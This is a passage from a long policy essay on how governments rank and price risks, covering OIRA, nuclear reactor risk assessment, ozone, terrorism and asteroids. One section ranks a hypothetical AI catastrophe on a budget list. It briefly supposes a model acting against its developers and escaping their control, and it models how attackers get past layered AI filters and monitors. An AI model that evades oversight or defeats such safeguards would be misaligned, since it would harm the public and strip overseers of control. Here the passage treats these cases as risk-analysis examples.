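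They also found that OIRA's reviews consistently pushed toward weaker rules. Congress's audit office identified 17 rules that changed significantly during OIRA's review in a single year, 14 of them from the EPA. None of the EPA's rules became stricter. Some lost provisions or came into force later, and others ended up with cheaper options.

OIRA mostly waited for agencies to send it rules, so it rarely noticed a hazard that an agency was ignoring. The EPA added only seven substances to its list of hazardous air pollutants in about two decades, until Congress named 189 itself in 1990. A 1974 law also required the EPA to limit contaminants in drinking water. Twelve years later it had set limits for 23, and Congress ordered it to regulate 83 more. OIRA later approved many of the resulting rules, which Bagley and Revesz take as proof that the benefits exceeded the costs. The approvals are weaker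 evidence than that, since OIRA could hardly have blocked rules that Congress had ordered. Breyer describes Congress as the body that overreacts, but in these cases it corrected years of neglect that the expert reviewers had not addressed.

In 2001 OIRA tried to fill the gap. Its new head, John Graham, a co-author of the 60,000 estimate, began sending agencies public "prompt letters" that suggested where they might act. He asked the workplace safety agency to consider promoting defibrillators and encouraged the food regulator to address the risks of trans fats. OIRA sent 14 of these non-binding letters in about four years, and used some to ask for less regulation. In a 2003 letter, it passed on 49 proposals for reform, many from industry, including one to weaken customers' right to cancel purchases from door-to-door salesmen.

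Bagley and Revesz call the letters "a sideshow". OIRA had 22 people to review about 600 rules a year, which gave each of them roughly two weeks per rule and little time to look for neglected hazards. It put more effort into collecting suggestions for rules to cut than into the letters. Most of the first 71 suggestions came from a research centre led by a former head of OIRA, and OIRA gave 23 of the 71 high priority. Williams's worry about interest groups seems justified here, since OIRA's distance from the public did not keep organised lobbies away.

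Other assessments found that cost-benefit review had weaker effects, both good and bad. *Regulation* (2006), a policy magazine, pointed out that agencies had kept issuing rules under it, despite critics' fears, but that the rules' net benefits had not measurably risen as supporters had hoped. *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions* found only a "tenuous" link between the analysis and what governments decided. OIRA may have done less harm than Bagley and Revesz suggest, but nobody has shown that it moved effort from small risks to large ones.

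### Britain and the Netherlands

Britain was one of two European governments that tried a gentler approach. In 2008 it set up the Risk and Regulation Advisory Council to help ministers and officials respond more sensibly to public risks. The council could only advise, with no power to block a rule or move money. It brought together people with a stake in a particular risk and tried to work out why the response was growing out of proportion. One of its cases was the inspection of trees, which kill about six people a year in Britain. The council published guidance and a final report, then closed in 2009. Later that year the government created the Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks the evidence behind individual rules. Britain then had a reviewer of rules, as the United States did, but no longer had a body that looked at risk more broadly.

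In the first half of the 2010s, the Dutch interior ministry ran a programme on risk and responsibility to counter the "risk-regulation reflex", the habit of answering every accident with a new rule without first asking whether the rule is worth having. The programme had no formal powers either. It organised discussions among officials and politicians and commissioned research, but left no office that could rank risks when it ended. Some of its research suggested that citizens were calmer after an accident than politicians assumed. If that is generally true, insulating officials from the public solves only part of the problem, because politicians may be reacting to public panic that they have imagined.

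None of these bodies had the power to shift resources, which Breyer wanted his group to have, so their records cannot show whether his group would work. But they suggest that governments find it easier to keep an office that reviews rules one at a time than one that compares hazards.

### An AI catastrophe on the list

If Congress created Breyer's group today and told it to include AI, the staff would first have to divide the subject into separate risks, because "AI" is too broad to rank, just as "chemicals" would be. The entries could include wrong diagnoses by medical software, help with making biological weapons, and a catastrophe in which people lose control of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time).

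The staff would then need a common scale. The size of each hazard is a poor one, because money spent on a huge hazard does no good if nobody knows how to reduce it. Following Breyer, they could rank programmes by the cost of preventing one expected death. For a rare disaster, the calculation is:

expected deaths prevented per year = yearly probability × deaths if it happens × share of the risk removed

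The figures in this example are invented. Each programme costs $100 million a year. The AI catastrophe would kill 100 million Americans. The programme against it pays for testing and security at AI companies and would remove 1% of the risk. Some of the group's experts put the yearly probability of the catastrophe at 1 in 10 million, and others at 1 in 1,000.

| Programme (invented figures) | Expected deaths prevented per year | Cost per death prevented |
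|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, if the probability is 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | $100,000 |
| Radon in homes | 40 | $2.5 million |
| Safer road junctions | 25 | $4 million |
| Checks on medical AI software | 10 | $10 million |
| Cleaning a minor waste site | 0.5 | $200 million |
| AI catastrophe, if the probability is 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | $1 billion |

The same programme ranks first or last depending on the probability of the scenario, which is disputed. It overtakes the waste site once the probability exceeds 1 in 2 million a year, and it reaches the top above 1 in 25,000. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within ten years comes to roughly 1 in 100 a year, far above both thresholds. A sceptic who thinks the scenario is fantasy will put the probability below both. The choice of discount rate hardly matters by comparison. Even at Morrall's 10%, a death ten years away counts for about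 two-fifths of a death today, while the dispute over probability changes the result by a factor of 10,000.

The share of the risk that the programme removes is also a guess. If it removed only a hundredth of 1%, the higher probability would put the deaths prevented at 10 a year, the same as for the checks on medical software. The group could compare houses before and after radon treatment, but it can't make a similar comparison for an AI catastrophe.

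The group would probably handle the dispute according to its habits. Officials who had spent their careers asking for evidence might use the lower probability or leave the catastrophe off the list until someone produced better data. Leaving it off would affect the budget in the same way as giving it a probability of zero. Officials who accepted the higher probability could take money from radon reduction and road safety programmes, which save a fairly predictable number of people every year, and spend it on a programme that might achieve nothing.

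The group's conclusions would be more reliable if it compared different ways of preventing the same catastrophe. Suppose, again with invented figures, that testing AI models for $100 million would remove 1% of the risk of an AI-assisted biological attack, and that screening orders for synthetic DNA for $150 million would remove 3%. Screening would remove twice as much risk per dollar however likely the attack is, because the disputed probability is the same for both measures. The staff would still have to estimate how well each measure works, but they could learn something from trials. Different departments might run the two measures, as with lead, so a central group is well placed to compare them.

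The group could shift fewer resources than the table suggests. Congress could let it transfer a modest pool of federal money for research, testing and inspection, and could require every agency to calculate its estimates in the same way. The group could not take the money that companies spend on complying with a waste rule and use it to test AI models. It also could not assign radon inspectors to work that requires machine-learning engineers. For most large changes, it would have to persuade Congress to act on its recommendations.

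### Who chooses the number?

At Breyer's confirmation hearing in 1994, Senator Joseph Biden called him "presumptuous and elitist" and was glad that a judge could not put such policies into effect. Public Citizen, the consumer group founded by Ralph Nader, also attacked his views. The fears about Breyer himself proved largely unfounded. *Justice Breyer's Friendly Legacy for Environmental Law* (2023) found that he voted in a way sympathetic to environmentalists in the great majority of environmental cases before the Court. But that is evidence about one judge, and presidents would choose other people to run the group.

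The objection to the institution is harder to dismiss. Stein drew on the economist Ludwig von Mises, who argued that elected representatives keep control of officials through detailed rules, even though those rules can produce absurd results. If officials have more room for judgement, voters have less control over them. Stein thought Breyer acknowledged this argument but did not answer it satisfactorily.

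Breyer argued that a central group would "reduce a mass of individual decisions to a smaller number of policy choices". At present, dozens of offices each decide how much to spend on saving a life, and hardly anyone outside them notices. If a single group published its criteria, Congress and the public could see what the government was doing and object to it. Elected politicians already delegate many decisions to officials, and Breyer did not think delegating them to a better organised group was any less democratic.

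This is a good argument for publishing a ranking, but a weaker one for letting the group move money by itself, since voters may understand a decision and still have no say in it. The difference matters most for an AI catastrophe, where the probability chosen almost entirely determines the policy. If the group put the probability at 1 in 10 million and cut the programme, it would have made one of the largest decisions in the budget and presented it as a technical estimate.

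The group could instead publish the list at several probabilities, along with the thresholds at which the order changes. Congress would then have one fairly clear question to answer. In the invented example, it would have to decide whether it thinks the yearly chance is above or below 1 in 25,000. This fits Breyer's promise of fewer and clearer choices, and it is compatible with Kuran and Sunstein's view that a democracy may depart from an expert ranking. Kahan and colleagues left critics of expert rule to design procedures that are rational and also respect people's different worldviews, and publishing such a list would be a modest attempt at one.

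It would also bring back the problem the group was meant to solve. Members of Congress might well have given a higher number the week after Jacob Coxon's post than the week before, although the post contained no new measurement of the risk. To reduce that effect, Congress could set the date of the decision a year ahead and require any member who wanted to change the number to say what new evidence had appeared since the last vote.

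## How the US nuclear regulator priced reactor meltdowns

Congress would not need to vote on the probability of a catastrophe if engineers could calculate it. The fullest attempt to calculate such a probability has been for nuclear reactors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, had almost no record of meltdowns to work from, but by 2012 its staff could estimate the dollar value of a filter that would be useful only after a meltdown.

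Early reviewers of reactor safety mostly did not use probabilities, so they could not tell worried voters how likely a meltdown was. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes their approach as conservative and qualitative. They assumed certain accidents would happen, required designs that could survive them with a margin, and required several barriers between the fuel and the public, a principle called defence in depth.

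### Building a probability out of parts

Meltdowns are rare, but pumps and valves fail fairly often, and plants record those failures. Probabilistic risk assessment uses the records to estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened.

Analysts begin by listing initiating events, such as a broken pipe or the loss of outside power. For each one they draw an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. Some paths end safely and others end in core damage, when the fuel overheats and starts to break down or melt. To find the chance of failure at a branch, analysts draw a fault tree, which traces a system's failure back to the parts that could cause it. If any one of several parts can disable the system, analysts add the parts' failure rates, which is accurate enough when the rates are small. If the system fails only when several parts all fail, they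 multiply the rates. They then multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities along each path to core damage and add the results. The total is the core-damage frequency, usually given per reactor-year, or one reactor running for one year.

Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years and has two diesel generators. Each generator fails if its battery is dead (1 chance in 100) or its fuel pump jams (also 1 in 100), so it fails about 1 time in 50. Both fail together 1 time in 2,500, which leaves the plant without power once in 50,000 years. If operators then fail to restore power in time 1 time in 10, this sequence damages the core once in 500,000 years.

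That answer is right only if the generators fail independently. If they stand in the same basement, a flood can stop both. Suppose a shared cause like this disables both generators in 1 of every 1,000 power losses. The chance of losing both rises from 4 in 10,000 to 14 in 10,000, and the expected frequency of core damage becomes about once in 143,000 years. An analyst who left out shared causes would make the plant look more than three times as safe as it is, even with perfect data on batteries and pumps.

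### The 1975 study and Three Mile Island

The first full assessment of this kind was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. MIT professor Norman Rasmussen directed it with Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor. It took three years and cost $3 million. According to the NRC's history of the study, some officials wanted to prove that reactors were safe by comparing meltdowns with other disasters, natural and human-made. The team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. The team had limited data, but the executive summary presented the low probabilities so confidently that it hid their uncertainty.

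Critics attacked the calculations so fiercely that in 1977 the NRC asked a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. According to another NRC history, the committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and objected to the summary's "soothing tones". In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the claim that the risks were minimal. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* described the withdrawal as a psychological boost for opponents of nuclear energy. A former NRC official recalled that it had "a chilling effect on the staff".

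The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, had also reviewed the study and mostly agreed with Lewis's committee, but disagreed about the direction of the study's errors. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study had probably overstated the risk, and that if it had understated the risk, it had done so by a factor of less than four.

Two months after the NRC's withdrawal, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A small coolant leak and operator mistakes were central to the accident, and the 1975 study had identified both as significant contributors to meltdown risk. The accident revived interest in the method and was good evidence that fault trees can direct attention to the right weaknesses, but a single accident could hardly show whether 1 in 20,000 was the right number.

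### How safe is safe enough?

A presidential commission on Three Mile Island recommended that the NRC set safety goals, and the agency adopted two in 1986. The first is that nuclear power should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health. The second is that its risk to society should be no greater than that of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

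The NRC attached numbers to these goals. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. If that person's yearly chance of dying in other accidents is 5 in 10,000, a reactor may add at most 5 in 10 million. Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported a similar limit for cancer, under which reactors should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer from other causes.

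These limits cover deaths, so an accident that forces everyone out of a region but kills few people can fall within them. In 1998 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety recommended making it a fundamental goal to limit the chance of core damage itself to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year (NRC 2000). The 1986 statement isn't a regulation, but Travers (2001) noted in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* that it had shaped the guidelines the NRC uses to consider new requirements for existing plants.

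Such requirements have to pass the backfit rule, which covers changes that the NRC imposes on a plant's design, equipment or procedures after licensing it. ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987) summarises a ruling that an earlier version of the rule was unlawful because it let the agency consider costs improperly. Under the version adopted in 1988, the NRC may not weigh costs when it decides what "adequate protection" of the public requires. For most improvements beyond that level, NRC (1998) says that the change must substantially increase overall protection and that the increase must justify the cost. A cheap measure with a tiny benefit therefore fails, even if its benefit exceeds its cost.

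### Pricing a filter after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The United States had 31 reactors with the same general type of containment, the shell meant to hold in radioactive material. After a meltdown, steam and hydrogen can build up inside until the shell fails. Operators can prevent this by opening a vent, but the escaping gas carries radioactive material. An external filter would trap most of that material.

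In 2012 the NRC ordered the owners of these reactors to install reliable vents. It treated this as a matter of adequate protection and applied no cost test. Its staff then considered whether to require vents that would work during a meltdown, and whether to add filters. The NRC's *Evaluation of Options* (2012) used a core-damage frequency of 1 in 50,000 per reactor-year, based on earlier risk assessments and engineering judgement.

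The staff measured radiation exposure in person-rem, the sum of the doses that everyone in a population receives, and valued each person-rem at the NRC's price of $2,000. Filters would reduce the expected dose to people within 50 miles by 8.2 person-rem per reactor-year, after allowing for how unlikely an accident is. That reduction is worth $16,400 a year, or about $290,000 in present value over the 25 years an average reactor would still run, at a 3% discount rate. The staff calculated the other benefits in a similar way, then repeated the calculations assuming accidents were ten times as frequent.

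| Filtered vent, thousands of dollars per reactor | Core damage 1 in 50,000 a year | Core damage 1 in 5,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Public radiation doses avoided | 290 | 2,900 |
| Workers' doses avoided | 19 | 190 |
| Damage avoided outside the plant | 600 | 6,000 |
| Damage avoided at the plant | 430 | 4,300 |
| Installation | −15,000 | −15,000 |
| Operation | −1,100 | −1,100 |
| NRC's own costs | −27 | −27 |
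| Net result (rounded) | −14,800 | −2,700 |

Filters cost more than their benefits were worth in both columns. On these figures, they would break even only if core damage were about 12 times as frequent as the staff's best estimate, or roughly 1 in 4,200 a year. Stronger vents without filters would cost only about $2 million. They came much closer to breaking even at the best estimate, with a net loss of $1.25 million, and had a net gain of $5.7 million at the higher frequency.

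Other assumptions could also change the answer. If the staff combined the higher frequency with a price of $4,000 per person-rem, which the NRC was considering, the benefits of filters exceeded their costs by about $350,000. A pessimistic simulation put the economic damage from one accident at $33 billion. Even at the lower frequency, this raised the benefit of avoiding damage outside the plant from $600,000 to $11.6 million. However, some outsiders told the staff that a filter might cost $30 million to $45 million, and GAO, Congress's audit office, later judged the staff's cost estimate unreliable. The staff admitted in NRC's *Regulatory Analysis and Backfitting for the Consideration of Additional Requirements* that the results were "very sensitive to the assumptions made".

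The staff recommended filters anyway, because of benefits it had not given a dollar value. An older study of one such plant had found that the containment would fail in about three-quarters of core-damage accidents, so public safety depended heavily on preventing meltdowns. A filter would strengthen the containment. It would also make operators' work safer in an emergency, help control hydrogen and reduce the need for mass evacuation. Most countries with these reactors had installed filters or planned to.

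These arguments are reasonable, but the staff could not put a dollar value on any of them, and some overlapped with benefits already in the table. For example, a filter that keeps land clean reduces property damage as well as evacuation. To justify filters at the best estimate, the unpriced benefits would have to be worth almost $15 million per reactor, more than ten times all the priced benefits combined.

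In March 2013 the Commission ordered the stronger vents and sent the question of filters to a slower rulemaking process. Both measures had failed the staff's best-estimate calculation, the filters by much more than the vents. Beyond Nuclear, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, reported that four of the five commissioners had voted against ordering filters immediately. Three of those four supported the rulemaking.

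In 2012 the staff had borrowed a general figure for core damage. It then built a more detailed model that traced accidents from the loss of power to the release of radioactive material, using new earthquake estimates and testing how much human error mattered. Satorius (2015), in *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction*, reported that core damage from a long power loss was less likely than the staff had thought. Without filters, the risk of fatal cancer for someone living nearby was less than a tenth of the NRC's limit. In the scenario the staff tested, the risk stayed within the limits even if nobody evacuated. Pumping water onto the molten core would also protect the containment, and plant owners already planned to do that.

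The staff dropped its recommendation. The Commission ended the rulemaking on August 19, 2015, according to NRC's *Closure of Tier 3 Recommendations 5.2 and 6*. The vote was 3 to 1, and Senator Ed Markey complained in a statement republished in TMIA's *Markey* (2015) that the NRC would not even ask for public comment on filters.

Satorius acknowledged that filters would reduce the area of land left uninhabitable and the number of people who had to stay away. Most countries seemed to consider the benefit after a severe accident reason enough to use filters. The NRC multiplied that benefit by the small probability of such an accident. Its safety goals also measured health risks to individuals, so the loss of a town counted for little at the first test. A regulator that measured the loss of land could have reached a different decision from the same engineering.

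### What five melted reactors can prove

By the time of the Fukushima accident, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 15,000 reactor-years. The three best-known accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, amount to about one per 5,000 reactor-years. That is ten times the NRC staff's best estimate of one core-damage accident per 50,000 reactor-years, and equal to the higher frequency the staff tested. If the best estimate had been right for every reactor, the probability of three or more such accidents would have been about 0.4%.

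But the staff's estimate was for particular American plants, not for every reactor in the world. Chernobyl was a Soviet design with no American counterpart in commercial use, and the Japanese regulator had failed to make Fukushima ready for a large tsunami. The count is also debatable. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, so counting reactors instead of accidents gives five meltdowns in 15,000 reactor-years, or one in 3,000.

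Even if the count is right, three accidents are consistent with a wide range of accident rates. If accidents are independent and their average rate has stayed constant, a standard 95% interval runs from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700 per reactor-year. The 1975 estimate of 1 in 20,000 is just inside it. This record is too imprecise to settle a calculation whose result changes when the frequency changes twelvefold.

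A record without core damage at the American plants would be even weaker evidence about which column of the staff's table was right. The 31 reactors had about 775 reactor-years left to run in total. The chance of no core damage in that time is about 98% if the risk is 1 in 50,000 per reactor-year, and still about 86% if it is 1 in 5,000.

The same calculation gives a weaker bound on the risk from AI. A decade without an AI catastrophe would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly chance above about 26%. Even that bound assumes that the danger stayed constant while the technology changed.

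### What carries over to AI

Several researchers have nevertheless tried to adapt the method to AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a way to estimate the likelihood and severity of harms along specified paths from a hazard to its consequences. Analysts search for hazards systematically by considering a system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the areas of life it could affect. They then combine their estimates in a risk report card.

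*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, calls this approach robust and defensible but says the nuclear version fits AI poorly, because classical assessment assumes that engineers can list most of the ways a system could fail in advance. Large language models work in open-ended settings, their reasoning is hard to inspect, and their output can mask errors. A checklist may help analysts notice more hazards, but it doesn't supply failure rates like those available for pumps and generators.

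The reactor method of estimating risk from component failure data partly applies to AI. Suppose a company wants to know how often a malicious user could get instructions for a weapon from its model. In tests, a filter on requests misses 1 harmful attempt in 100, and a separate monitor on answers misses 1 in 50. If the two fail independently, 1 attempt in 5,000 succeeds. If the monitor misses everything that gets past the filter, because both rely on similar models with the same blind spot, 1 in 100 succeeds. The two generators in one basement have the same problem, and engineers can look for it in AI safeguards by testing them together.

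Unlike floods and worn batteries, attackers also learn from failure. Someone who makes 5,000 independent attempts, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance of success, has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and someone who adjusts after each attempt may do much better. The NRC staff's 2015 model left out sabotage and terrorism. An AI assessment that did the same would omit much of what people fear about AI.

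AI's failure paths are also less well known than a reactor's. Engineers understood heat and water well enough to trace how a small leak could uncover a reactor's fuel before it had happened on a large scale. Nobody has that kind of understanding of how a model might come to act against its developers' wishes and then escape their control. Analysts can draw a tree for that scenario, but they would have to guess the probability at most branches and could easily leave out an important one. Methods for putting a price on the losses are also unsettled.

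Reactors also change slowly. The NRC staff could assume that a plant would run for another 25 years in much the same form, so data from one year were useful in the next. An AI company may retrain its model within months or connect it to new tools, and a failure rate measured on the old version may not apply to the new one. The adapted framework's developers say that AI's ability to take on new contexts is one of their main difficulties.

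The most useful part of an AI assessment may therefore be its list of weak points. The 1975 study was more useful for identifying the dangers of small leaks and operator error than for its estimate that a reactor had a 1 in 20,000 chance of melting down each year. An AI regulator could require companies to publish the failure paths they find, then use those to decide which safeguard to fix first.

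## How governments priced ozone loss, terrorism and asteroid impacts

Reactor engineers could at least count failures of parts such as pumps. Officials who had to put a value on ozone loss, terrorist attacks and asteroid impacts had no such parts to test and few or no past disasters to count. They and their critics used other inputs in their calculations, some of which were much better substitutes for a record of past events than others.

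### A forecast of skin cancer

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and plastic foam because the chemicals were so stable. That stability also let CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere without breaking down. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that strong ultraviolet light there would eventually split CFCs and release chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so the same atom can go on to destroy more. Ozone absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet-B radiation, so a thinner layer would mean more skin cancer.

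EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) used a chain of estimates because no death statistics showed harm from ozone loss. EPA first assumed that without limits CFC use would grow by about 4% a year until 2000 and then 2.5% a year until 2050. With that growth, a model of the atmosphere projected an ozone loss of 50% or more by the end of the 21st century. From studies of sunlight and disease, EPA estimated that each 1% increase in ultraviolet-B would raise the number of common skin cancers by 1% to 3%. Among Americans born before 2075, the result was 178 million extra cases of the common skin cancers, 890,000 extra melanomas and 3.7 million extra deaths.

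The agency valued each death at $3 million, a figure that rose over time with incomes, and discounted future costs and benefits by 2% a year. At that rate, a dollar of benefit in 50 years is worth 37 cents today, compared with about 5 cents at a 6% rate.

The EPA compared several sets of limits. One closely resembled the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that froze CFC use and then halved it in stages. The treaty also froze the use of halons, related chemicals found in fire extinguishers. This set of limits would prevent almost all of the deaths and bring benefits of nearly $3.6 trillion through 2075, at a cost of $21 billion to $40 billion. A freeze on CFCs alone would achieve more than 90% of that benefit, because most of the forecast damage came from decades of growth in CFC use.

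The agency then tested whether the limits would still pass under different assumptions. The table counts only the value of deaths avoided and uses the agency's lower cost estimate.

| Assumption | Deaths avoided, $ billion | Cost, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 3,440 | 21 |
| No discounting | 43,214 | 60 |
| Discounting at 6% | 54 | 5 |
| Weaker link between ultraviolet light and cancer | 1,845 | 21 |
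| Ozone loss never exceeds 30% | 1,947 | 21 |
| Death rates from all causes fall 75% by 2100 | 1,110 | 21 |
| Discounting at 6% and $2 million per death | 36 | 5 |

The choice of discount rate changed the benefit 800-fold, and the limits still passed easily.

These tests all assume that the basic theory was right. Suppose instead that either the forecast was right or CFCs were harmless. At the higher cost of $40 billion, the limits would break even if the forecast had a 40/3,575 chance of being right, or about 1 in 90. By then the theory had held up through more than a decade of research, so a sceptic would have struggled to defend odds that low.

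### Sceptics who changed their minds

In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply every spring, which no model had predicted. A hole in the sky is the sort of vivid image that can start an availability cascade, but the EPA left it out of the calculation. The agency also left out a NASA panel's March 1988 finding that linked the hole to CFCs, on the grounds that scientists did not yet understand the losses well enough. The most frightening evidence therefore did not affect the EPA's figures, though it may have had a large effect on the politics, since the discovery had made people more worried about ozone in general.

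White House economists had compared the costs and benefits before the treaty. Moore's *Ozone Background Paper* (1987), a memo written that May for the Council of Economic Advisers, put the benefits of a freeze and a 20% cut at about 100 times the cost. The council had a record of opposing expensive rules. In *Stratospheric Ozone* (Council of Economic Advisers, 1987), a statement for a meeting with President Reagan that June, the economists said they had begun as sceptics and complained that environmentalists had too often been like the boy who cried wolf. They had come to support a strong treaty only after examining the data. *Stratospheric Ozone* (Domestic Policy Council, 1987), a paper for the president's cabinet-level advisers, set the goal of a policy whose benefits outweighed its costs and described the costs of inaction as "potentially enormous".

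Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed the protocol that September. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1987) proposed matching limits in December, and the agency made them final in August 1988. Its own full analysis therefore appeared after the main decision, so the memos from May and June are better evidence that cost-benefit reasoning contributed to that decision. They also show that White House economists could use the method to support a stricter rule, although OIRA's record might suggest otherwise.

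The EPA would not impose the limits unless the treaty came into force, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. One reason was that some countries might stay out of the treaty if the United States had already acted. By the EPA's figures, if the United States had cut its CFC use alone, it would have paid the same $21 billion to $40 billion but prevented only about 1.2 million of the 3.7 million deaths.

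Waiting to cut CFC emissions would have let the damage keep building up, because CFCs remain in the air for decades or longer. The EPA calculated that emissions of the two main types would have to fall by about 85% just to stop their concentrations rising. Some people still wanted to wait. *The Chlorofluorocarbon Problem*, an article in the magazine *Resources*, argued that sweeping action was premature because the science was so uncertain and further limits would be expensive, and that scientists could learn a lot while emissions stayed at their current level.

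The forecasts were unstable. An earlier EPA estimate, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Decision Near on Curbs Against Ozone Depletion*, was 800,000 extra deaths by 2075. The later figure of 3.7 million was higher partly because it covered the full lifetimes of everyone born before 2075. *EPA’s 32 Trillion Negligible Risk* (2011), from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, accused the agency of grossly overstating the risk and pointed out that nobody had measured the predicted long-term rise in ultraviolet light. That is weak evidence against the 1988 forecast, which described a world without limits, because the rise would not have appeared if the limits worked. For the same reason, observation cannot confirm the 3.7 million deaths.

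### How many attacks would justify the spending?

Terrorists, unlike the chlorine atoms that destroy ozone, change their behaviour in response to government policy, so there is no physical model of how often they will attack. The United States had a record of attacks by the end of 2001, but most of the deaths in it occurred on a single day, 11 September. Officials who want to justify a security measure can instead use break-even analysis, which calculates the yearly number of attacks at which the measure's benefits would equal its costs.

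The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart did this for the whole increase in domestic security spending after September 11, not for a single rule. As Slate published their explanation, they took the security of 2001 as given and evaluated only what governments had added since. The calculation has this form:

required attacks per year = yearly cost / (loss from one attack × share of the loss that security averts)

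In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, Mueller and Stewart put the yearly cost of counterterrorism at $75 billion. That included $15 billion for intelligence and $10 billion for state and local governments, and most of the rest was other federal spending. They called the total very conservative. It left out private companies' spending and the cost of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

For the loss they used a real plot. In 2010 a man tried to set off a car bomb in Times Square, New York, and street vendors raised the alarm. In Nieman Watchdog, Mueller and Stewart estimated that the bomb might have killed a dozen people and caused $100 million of harm, counting both lives and property. To justify the spending, the authorities would have had to deal with 1,667 such attacks a year. Dividing $75 billion by $100 million gives only 750, so the figure implies that the extra security would avert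 45% of the losses:

$75 billion / ($100 million × 0.45) = 1,667

That is more than four attacks a day. Mueller and Stewart (2011) concluded in *Terror, Security, and Money* that officials had a duty to tell the public how limited the risk was and to spend the money sensibly, regardless of political pressure.

Terrorists were not bombing American cities four times a day before 2001, and nobody believes they would be doing so without the new measures, so the criticism is convincing for car bombs. But the number of attacks needed to justify the spending depends on the kind of attack the analyst chooses. At $9 million a life, the almost 3,000 deaths on September 11 are a loss of about $27 billion, not counting property, and the spending would break even at about six such attacks a year. If the full loss from such an attack were $200 billion, the spending would break even at slightly less than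 one a year. For a nuclear bomb that did $5 trillion of damage, it would break even at one attack every 30 years.

A defender of the budget can therefore keep choosing a larger attack until the spending passes. Mueller and Stewart regard this focus on worst cases as one of the main mistakes officials make. In the abstract quoted in Schneier's *Counterterrorism Security Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2011), they also accuse officials of inflating what terrorists can do and adding probabilities that they should multiply. If a plot needs three steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance of success, its overall chance is 1 in 1,000, but adding the three chances gives 3 in 10.

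The critics have no record of nuclear terrorism either, so they cannot prove that once in 30 years is too often. But they can point to the many steps such a plot requires and ask the spending's defenders to put a probability on each. The share of losses averted is also an assumption. Guards at one target may send an attacker to another. If so, the true share is lower than it seems, and the spending is justified only if attacks are even more frequent.

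These calculations came after the decision. In the decade after September 11, the United States increased its domestic security spending by more than $1 trillion in total, and Mueller and Stewart found little sign that officials had applied the methods that were standard for other risks. Kuran and Sunstein would have blamed public pressure. In *Behavioral Public Choice*, Viscusi and Gayer (2015) suggest another cause, which is that officials misjudge risks in the same ways as voters and can make those errors permanent through policy. If they are right, insulating officials from the public would remove the pressure but not the officials' own fear.

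Ozone fits the usual account of public fear less well. Sunstein (2005), in *The Availability Heuristic, Intuitive Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Climate Change*, warned that people tend not to "see" slow, long-term harms until it is too late, and contrasted Americans' caution about terrorism with their calm about the climate. He also allowed that people will support regulation without a vivid example if the benefits seem to outweigh the costs. CFC limits were cheap, with industry estimating that a freeze would cost about $1 billion up to 2000. The low cost probably made it easier for officials to act on a forecast.

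### Counting asteroids before they hit

Asteroid impacts are even rarer than large terrorist attacks. The closest thing to a modern example is the object that exploded over Tunguska, a remote part of Siberia, in 1908. In 1998 NASA adopted a ten-year goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth objects more than a kilometre across, which could do damage worldwide. In 2002 it asked a team of specialists whether to look for smaller ones as well, and the team answered in NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003).

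The team first had to estimate how many such objects there are. Erosion has worn away all but the youngest of Earth's craters, but the Moon's remain, and scientists had used them since the 1980s to estimate how often objects of each size arrive. Telescope surveys provided a separate check. If a survey sees 100 asteroids in a certain size range and astronomers already knew of 60 of them, the existing catalogue is probably about 60% complete. Military and scientific sensors that detect small objects exploding in the atmosphere provided another check.

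The lunar craters implied fewer small asteroids than the telescopes did. The team relied mostly on the telescope data, accepting that its figures might be too high by a factor of about two. In its formula, halving the diameter gives roughly five times as many objects. The team estimated that about 20,000 objects larger than 140 metres have orbits that pass close to Earth's.

Calculations from orbital mechanics then put the average object's chance of hitting Earth at about 8.4 in a billion per year. With 20,000 such objects, that means about one impact every 6,000 years, a frequency that casualty records could not have revealed.

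To estimate the damage from smaller impacts on land, the team used calculations of blast effects, which scientists understand fairly well from nuclear explosions. The team placed the area of destruction at different points on a map of the world's population and counted the people inside it. Only about a quarter of impacts would kill anyone, because the rest would hit the sea or empty regions.

Much less was known about impacts large enough to change the climate. Here the team took published research on how much energy would cause a global disaster and made a rough assumption about how many people would die. An object about 1.6 kilometres across would kill 10% of humanity, the next size up would kill 20%, and so on. Objects in the 1.6-kilometre group hit Earth about three times in ten million years, and a tenth of the world's population was then 600 million people:

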